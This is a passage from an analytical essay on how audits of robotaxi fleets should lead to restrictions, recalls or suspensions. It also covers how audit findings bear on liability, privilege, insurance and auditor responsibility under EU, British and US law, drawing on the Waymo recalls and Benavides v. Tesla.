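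The restriction in May was Waymo's second. According to its July report to NHTSA, the Field Safety Committee had already restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix entries in April. The committee lifted that limit after the company changed its operations to improve the cars' awareness of closures and response to them, but the Bay Area entries followed. The eleven autumn entries show that the June remedy didn't end the problem either.

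Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that, by the June recall, Waymo had followed the same pattern with school buses, floods and construction zones. Each time, it kept operating after a quick fix, more incidents followed, and a recall came only after prominent news stories. He concedes that the timing doesn't prove the stories caused the recalls. His explanation for the pattern is that limits on where cars may go are hard to maintain, because nobody can track every hazard in real time.

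That is a good objection to restrictions that depend on a list of known closures, since a road crew can put out cones that nobody has entered in a database. It is a weaker objection to a ban on all freeway driving, which needs no such list. A broad restriction prevents more trips but depends less on the operator's knowledge of the roads.

Cars banned from freeways can't show that they now handle freeway closures. The operator can collect that evidence with staff behind the wheel and then reopen in stages. Suppose 5% of a hypothetical fleet returns first, and these cars meet 100 freeway closures a week. If the old software entered 1 closure in 100, the operator needs 300 encounters without an entry, or three weeks, before the other cars return. If the whole fleet returned at once and the remedy failed, cars with the fault would meet 20 times as many closures in those three weeks.

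### Suspending a whole fleet

Suspending the fleet stops a shared fault in every car at once, including variants that engineers haven't found. In an information request, NHTSA asked Waymo which of its processes could lead to grounding the fleet, and an auditor should ask a company the same question before any fault appears. The company should name a person who can make that decision at night or on a holiday.

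During a nationwide suspension of robotaxis, many of the people who would have taken one will use a car with a human driver instead. Waymo's cars have about 4 injury crashes in the 6 million miles they drive each week. If half of those miles carry passengers, human drivers replacing only that half would have about 11 injury crashes, at the benchmark rate of 3.77 per million miles. By this rough calculation, a suspension would lead to about seven additional injury crashes a week, or about four if a quarter of the passenger miles moved to trains or weren't traveled at all.

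These numbers depend on a disputed benchmark, but the conclusion is fairly robust. If half of Waymo's miles are empty, suspension leaves the number of injury crashes unchanged when human drivers have twice as many per mile as Waymo's cars. The insurance institute's researchers found a ratio of more than five. The calculation also leaves out the empty miles that taxis drive, and including them would make suspension look worse.

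Average safety figures shouldn't settle the matter alone. Many people would accept several minor crashes to prevent one child's death, and a company that expects its good record to protect it has less reason to correct rare faults. But deaths around school buses are rare. NHTSA told Fox 7 Austin that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses in the ten years to 2023. Even a fault that greatly raised this risk might therefore hurt fewer people than taking the whole fleet off the road for months.

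This is a reason to restrict the cars narrowly, not to leave them alone. Austin asked Waymo to stop driving there for about eight hours a day, which would have prevented most encounters with the city's school buses and caused a small fraction of the disruption of a national suspension. Waymo should have agreed, at least until the remedy had passed the kind of test described above. The human drivers who passed the bus on 12 January don't weaken the case for a restriction, because each would have had to be corrected separately, while Waymo could restrict all its cars with one instruction.

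Suspension is the right response when the operator can't identify the dangerous conditions, or when the authority no longer believes what the operator tells it. After the Cruise crash in October 2023, California's DMV couldn't confine the risk to a time or place, and the company had not told it that the car had dragged a pedestrian, so restricting routes would not have solved either problem.

### From a finding to a review of the approval

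The UN's vehicle experts are considering how findings should lead to action. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed candidate amendments to UN Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, they include "explicit feedback loops from findings to corrective action and approval review" and an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The proposals are part of a work programme that runs to 2028.

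A useful feedback loop would send each major finding to the authority that approved the vehicle, with a deadline, a test for the remedy and the name of whoever decides whether it has passed. If the remedy fails, a review of the approval would start automatically. In the school bus case, almost a year passed between the remedy and the recall query. NHTSA had an investigation open throughout, but had set no public threshold at which new violations would lead to a decision on the remedy.

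A single failure would be a poor threshold for reviewing a large fleet's approval. If the cars meet 3,000 stopped buses a week and fail once in 5,000 encounters, which is the limit, a failure will occur about every 12 days. The sequential test for crash rates also works for these failures, with encounters counted instead of miles. The authority would review the approval when the results were 20 times as likely under the old failure rate as under the promised one.

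Approvals under the UN system apply across borders, so audit findings must be shared across borders too. If one country approves a vehicle and another finds that the remedy for a fault has failed, the approving authority needs the evidence, and every country where the vehicle drives needs to know about the review. The Commission's paper also proposes common rules for recognising safety management certificates. Without shared findings, a country could recognise a certificate before learning of a fault found elsewhere.

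There should also be rules for reactivating a system after a fault has cleared. Britain included the lack of such provisions among the gaps it listed in October. An emergency recovery plan should also cover how cars leave the road. If thousands of them stop where they are, they may block ambulances, so the plan should let each car finish its trip or drive to a depot unless the fault makes that dangerous.

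The United States has no vehicle approval that such a loop could reopen. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on work zones and continuous safety monitoring, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. Because the guidance is not binding, a state that issues permits could act sooner by requiring a remedy to pass a test before the state lifts any restriction.

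## How should audit results affect who pays and who is blamed?

A recall or a ban on freeway driving protects future road users, but it does not compensate people the car has already hurt. They have to claim compensation, and an audit report may become the most important document in the claim. Companies know this when they decide how hard to look for faults and how frankly to describe them.

### From the driver to the company

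After an ordinary crash, the injured person usually claims that the other driver was careless, and that driver's insurer pays. Under this system, called fault liability, the claimant has to prove that someone took less than reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if the manufacturer was careful. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

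A brake that cracks because of a bad casting is plainly defective. It is less clear whether software is defective if it turns across the path of one in every 170 fast cyclists, since human drivers make the same mistake. A court needs a standard of acceptable performance, and the failure rate limit in an audit plan is an obvious candidate.

A robotaxi has no driver who could be careless, and the law firm Hogan Lovells expects liability to arise more often from a fault in the vehicle. The victim may then have a claim against the manufacturer for a defect, the fleet operator for poor maintenance or for sending cars into unsuitable conditions, or the employer of a remote assistant who gave a wrong answer. If three companies share this work, each has a reason to blame the other two, which can delay the victim's compensation.

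| | EU, new directive | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victim | The manufacturer, though national traffic law may offer a quicker claim | The vehicle's insurer, which can then recover the money | Whichever company or person loses the lawsuit or settles |
| What the victim must prove | A defect, damage and a causal link, with help from presumptions | That the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself | Carelessness or a defect, under the law of the state |
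| What hiding evidence can cost | The court presumes a defect | Prison, once the offence is in force | Court sanctions, and sometimes an instruction that the jury may assume the worst |

### The European Union

EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. It will apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 law will continue to cover older cars. A correction in May moved the date forward by one day.

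The directive treats software as a product, and it treats a company that builds robotaxis for its own use as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, any recall of the product and its ability to keep learning.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose that defence if the software was within their control and the defect comes from the software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A robotaxi company that can update its cars therefore remains responsible for a fault it introduces in the third year of service, and for one it leaves uncorrected. But a later, better version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

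Proving a defect in a learned model could cost far more than the damages for a broken leg. Under the directive, once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

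An auditor's finding that cars exceed a limit in their approval rules could therefore help a claimant prove much of their case. A finding that the cars exceed only a stricter limit the operator set for itself would be evidence, but it would not trigger the presumption about mandatory rules.

### Great Britain

The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove a defect or carelessness, and the vehicle need only be a partial cause. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. If the owner failed to install an update that they should have known was critical to safety, the insurer still pays other people the car injures, but the policy can let it recover that money from the owner.

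This arrangement helps victims because they get paid before anyone has worked out what went wrong. It also passes the technical dispute to an insurer that can afford experts and will face the same manufacturer in later claims.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. A person in the car who is ready to take over generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. That protection ends if the car has signalled for the person to take control and the time allowed has run out.

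The Act also makes it a crime for such a company to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold required information. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, or 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers are also guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it. The official text of *Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Section 24* (2024) labels the basic offence "prospective", meaning it is not yet in force. The government also can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until the draft safety principles take effect.

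These offences would deter a company from hiding bad audit results. They would give it less reason to look for faults, because a company that never investigated has nothing to withhold. The duty to investigate has to come from elsewhere, such as the conditions of authorisation, which can require companies to collect and share information.

### The United States and Benavides v. Tesla

In the United States, liability for crashes comes mainly from state law, and no case has yet settled how it applies to driverless cars. The best-known verdict concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that required the driver to watch the road. On 25 April 2019, Autopilot was steering George McGee's Model S when he pressed the accelerator, dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon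 and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

McGee told police that he wasn't looking, and he settled separately with the victims, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash. But the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian but did not brake or warn him about them. According to the manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on roads like this one. In three months, the car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, which McGee often cleared by shifting into park and back into drive. Tesla had these records but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

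In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla, Marquette University Law School reports. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

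Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or at least cap the punitive damages at about $128 million, three times the compensation.

The case is mainly useful as a guide to evidence. A company's own logs can show that it knew about a pattern of misuse, and a jury can compare where a system was meant to operate with where the company let it operate. The case is a poor guide to how juries will divide responsibility for a robotaxi crash, because a robotaxi has no driver to bear 67% of it.

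*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the product was made, and that offering one safety feature shouldn't make a company liable for lacking others. The objection to hindsight is fair for hardware, which a manufacturer can't easily replace, but weaker for software. The trial judge noted that Tesla could have changed its driver monitoring through an over-the-air update at almost any time before the crash, so what the company learned after selling the car might matter too.

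### One audit report in court

Suppose the invented European robotaxi operator receives its audit report on 1 September. On 20 September a car running version 8.3 turns across the path of a woman riding an electric bicycle at 25 km/h and breaks her leg. The operator has not changed the cars' routes or installed a newer version. The cars entered service under the new directive. The woman brings claims for a defect and for carelessness.

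The operator relies on the report as proof of care, because an independent auditor found that the overall failure rate was within the limit and that version 8.3 was an improvement. The report helps the operator against the claim of carelessness, but much less against the claim of a defect, because that claim doesn't depend on care and she was in the group for which the fleet had failed.

Her lawyer uses the same report to prove that the operator knew about an uncorrected fault. The finding, rated "major", was that the evidence did not show version 8.3 meeting the limit. The lawyer asks who read it and when, and why the cars were still making these turns 19 days later.

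A formula from the American judge Learned Hand, who set it out in a 1947 case about a drifting barge, helps to explain why knowledge matters. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that avoiding these turns for six weeks would cost the operator €20,000. If 1% of the 28 or so failures expected in that time end in a collision that costs €200,000 on average, the expected loss is €56,000, so the operator should have changed the routes. But its own faulty program counted only 60 of every 210 failures, which would have put the expected loss at €16,000, less than the cost of the precaution. The audit turned a defensible decision into a careless one. A court might still decide that the operator should have noticed the program's error earlier.

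The report can also guide the court on the standard of care. Breaching the 0.5% limit would trigger the EU presumption of a defect if the limit were a mandatory safety rule, but here it comes only from the audit plan. Meeting the limit would not necessarily protect the operator either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried radios. He reasoned that an industry's usual practice may itself be careless. Courts should also avoid treating every missed internal target as proof of carelessness, because companies would then set themselves easier targets.

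None of this proves that the fault caused her crash. If correct software would have failed with 0.1% of fast cyclists and version 8.3 fails with 0.6%, the fault accounts for (0.6 − 0.1)/0.6, or about 83%, of version 8.3's failures with fast cyclists. That is above the "more likely than not" threshold in British and American courts, but judges are often wary of deciding one person's case from group statistics. A replay of the turn with the speed estimate corrected would be better evidence, so she needs the log as well as the report.

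### Does protection make companies look harder?

Companies argue that their audit reports should be privileged, meaning a court can't order them to hand the reports over. Without privilege, they say, a company that looks for faults creates evidence against itself, while one that doesn't look can say it didn't know about them. Victims' lawyers reply that privilege would keep injured people from getting the best evidence that a system was dangerous.

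A simple calculation shows that both can be right. A company gains from looking for faults if

*q*(*D* − *F* − *E*) > *C*,

where *q* is the chance of finding a fault, *D* the damages it avoids by correcting it, *F* the cost of the correction, *E* the extra damages it risks because the report proves that it knew, and *C* the cost of looking. Suppose that *q* is 10%, and that *D* is €10 million, *F* €2 million and *C* €0.5 million. If *E* is zero, looking is worth €0.8 million and the company looks. If *E* is €5 million, looking is worth €0.3 million and it doesn't. Privilege would bring *E* back to zero, but it would also make it harder for victims to prove their claims. If *D* then fell to €6 million, looking would be worth only €0.4 million, and the company still wouldn't look.

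Aviation provides the best evidence for protecting staff who report their mistakes. In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity from punishment if they promptly reported their own mistakes. The Danish air traffic company says it received 980 reports the following year, up from 15 the year before. The same law made it an offence not to report, so the increase can't be attributed to protection alone. More reports also don't necessarily mean fewer accidents, though staff can't correct hazards they don't know about.

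The Danish law protected people from punishment. US experience suggests that this matters more to those who report than protecting their company from lawsuits. After an American Airlines crash in Colombia in 1995, a federal court gave pilots' safety reports a qualified privilege. After a Comair crash in Kentucky in 2006, another federal court refused to grant one. Airlines' reporting programmes kept growing despite that ruling, whereas American's programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 because the company and the union disagreed about discipline.

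Environmental law offers a more direct test of privilege for companies. From 1993, more than 20 American states passed laws that made companies' environmental audits privileged, reduced penalties for violations they disclosed, or both. In a 1998 survey of manufacturing plants, the National Conference of State Legislatures found little difference in auditing between states with such laws and states without them. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed privilege and offered lower penalties instead. It waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it (generally within 21 days) and corrects it within 60 days. Toffel and Short (2011) compared plants that reported their own violations with similar plants that didn't, and found that the self-reporting plants went on to improve their compliance. Plants that report themselves may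 be more conscientious anyway, and matching them with similar plants can only partly correct for this.

The case for privilege is weaker still for the audits discussed here. An authority can require them, and the auditor draws the sample, so the company can't avoid a finding by not looking. Privilege might make employees franker in interviews, but the law can protect those interviews without hiding the whole report.

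### Protecting some evidence and not the rest

One compromise is to protect what people volunteer but not what machines record. If a remote assistant reports that she confirmed a car's plan before the picture had loaded, the court would not see her statement, and her employer could not punish her for it. The victim would still get the log, showing when the picture arrived and when she answered. The protection should not cover intoxication, deliberate harm or lies. Its drawback is that the log may not explain why she answered so quickly.

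Companies may also try to protect an audit from disclosure by commissioning it through lawyers. Britain's highest court limited this tactic in 1979, in a case about a British Rail employee killed in a train collision. The railway had refused to give his widow an internal report, which it had prepared both to improve safety and to help its lawyers. The judges ordered disclosure because preparing for a lawsuit was not the report's dominant purpose. By that test, a routine performance audit would rarely be privileged in Britain.

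Accident investigators' reports need a separate rule. A US statute bars the National Transportation Safety Board's reports from lawsuits for damages, so that nobody has a reason to influence its conclusions. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025) applied this ban to the board's reports on earlier Tesla crashes as well as the crash at issue, and extended it to safety recommendations. The victims could still use the factual reports of individual investigators. They could also cite earlier crashes from an NHTSA report, but only to show that Tesla had notice of the danger. In that case, at least, the victims had enough evidence to win without the board's conclusions.

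In 2014, by contrast, Britain's Court of Appeal allowed an air accident report as evidence in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The automated-vehicle inspectors created by the 2024 Act cannot decide who is to blame, but they can report facts from which others can infer it. Ministers can decide through regulations whether courts may use those reports. The American division between facts and conclusions would be a sensible model, though it would suit an investigator better than an auditor, whose main task is to judge whether a system met its standard.

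Giving companies credit for fixing faults promptly encourages them to act on what they find. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the product was defective or the company careless. Without that rule, a company might delay an update until a lawsuit ended. The rule doesn't protect a company that learned of a fault, waited to fix it, and then hurt someone. It generally covers the repair but not the investigation that led to it, so the audit report may still be available as evidence.

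A conditional safe harbour goes further by reducing a company's liability if it meets set requirements. A robotaxi operator might have to undergo a full audit by an auditor it didn't choose, keep complete logs, and respond to every major finding with a restriction or tested correction by the deadline. In return, it should get lower fines and protection from punitive damages, but the victim's compensation should stay the same. This fits EU law, as the new directive forbids countries to limit a manufacturer's product liability towards an injured person. The invented operator would not have qualified, because it left a major finding unaddressed and kept making the turns.

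### What insurers can do with an audit

An insurer can charge more for a fleet with poor findings, which gives the operator a reason to correct faults before anyone sues. Audits are especially useful for small fleets, whose claims records say little. Under a traditional actuarial rule, an insurer gives a fleet's own record a weight of

*Z* = √(*claims* / 1,082),

up to a maximum of 1, and bases the rest of the premium on similar fleets. A fleet with 43 claims gets a weight of about 0.2. If its claims rate is 80% below that of similar fleets, its premium falls by only 16%. An audit that confirms the mileage and finds few dangerous turns could justify a larger discount years earlier.

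Insurers also need the data to recover their money. In Britain, an insurer that has paid a victim can pursue the manufacturer only if it can show why the manufacturer is liable. The 2024 Act allows rules that require companies to share information with insurers, but the rules must specify the purpose. This limit matters because an operator that expects each frank finding to raise its premium has a new reason to write vague ones. It would be better to base premiums on the auditor's grades and how quickly the operator corrects faults than on the number of faults its staff report.

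Insurers can't replace a regulator. A very large company may carry most of the risk itself, and then no outside insurer has much reason to press it to improve safety. Insurers also respond to claims, and a car that frightens a cyclist without touching her rarely leads to a claim.

### Can a victim sue the auditor?

An auditor who carelessly passes a dangerous fleet may share responsibility for injuries the fleet later causes. The operator can sue the auditor under their contract, but an injured pedestrian has no such contract and must show that the auditor owed her a duty of care.

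In deciding whether an inspector owes a duty of care, British courts have distinguished damage to property from injury to people. In 1986 a surveyor from a classification society let the cargo ship *Nicholas H* sail with temporary repairs to a cracked hull, and it sank within days. The House of Lords decided in 1995 that the society owed no duty to the owners of the lost cargo. Three years later, the Court of Appeal decided that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft did owe a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. An auditor of robotaxis is closer to the aircraft inspector, because a faulty robotaxi can injure people.

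An auditor's liability also depends on what it promised to check. The German firm TÜV Rheinland audited the quality system of a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that such an auditor had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, but had to act on evidence that something was wrong. A French appeal court found in 2021 that the firm had been negligent. An auditor of robotaxis who never compares the operator's log with police reports risks a similar finding.

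Replacing private auditors with public ones may make audits more independent, but it may also leave victims with one fewer party to sue, because claims against the state are harder to bring. After a fire on a Boeing 707 in 1973 killed most of the people on board, the airline and victims' families sued the US government over the aircraft's certification. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that regulators' decision to rely on spot checks was a policy choice that the courts could not review in a claim for damages.

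Unlimited liability would drive out small audit firms and make the rest hedge their findings, while complete immunity would remove one of the few penalties for careless work. A reasonable compromise would make auditors liable for failing to follow the audit plan or ignoring clear warnings, require them to carry insurance, and protect them when an honest judgement later proves wrong. Under that rule, the auditor who rated the invented fault "major" instead of "critical", and explained how close the decision was, should not be liable.

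### Blaming the person who is left

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over goes wrong. The best-known example in driving is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross its path. The operator behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention and criticised Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. Prosecutors did not charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

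She was at fault, but so was a system that relied on one person to watch a mostly competent machine for hours. Remote assistants are in a weaker position because they see only what the company's software sends them. In the Austin school bus case, the assistant's wrong answer was easy to find in the log, but the log alone does not show whether a careful person would have answered correctly.

An auditor can test whether a wrong answer was the individual assistant's mistake by sending the same picture, at the same speed and with the same workload, to 20 other assistants who don't know it's a test. If nine of them also answer wrongly, the company needs to change the screen or the question. If all 20 answer correctly, individual error becomes a more convincing explanation, though up to about 14% of assistants might still make the same mistake.

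Liability rules affect a company's incentive to blame a person. In the Benavides case, each percentage point of responsibility that the jury put on the driver reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $1.3 million. A robotaxi company has less incentive to blame its own employee, because employers generally have to pay for their staff's carelessness at work, but the incentive returns if a contractor employs the assistants. The EU directive largely removes it where the car is also defective, since a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by pointing to someone else's mistake.

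Compensation rules don't protect assistants from dismissal or prosecution. The British immunity for people in charge of automated cars covers only someone inside the vehicle, not an assistant in a control room. Before anyone disciplines or charges an assistant, the investigator should have to establish what was on her screen, how old the picture was and how many other cars were waiting for an answer.
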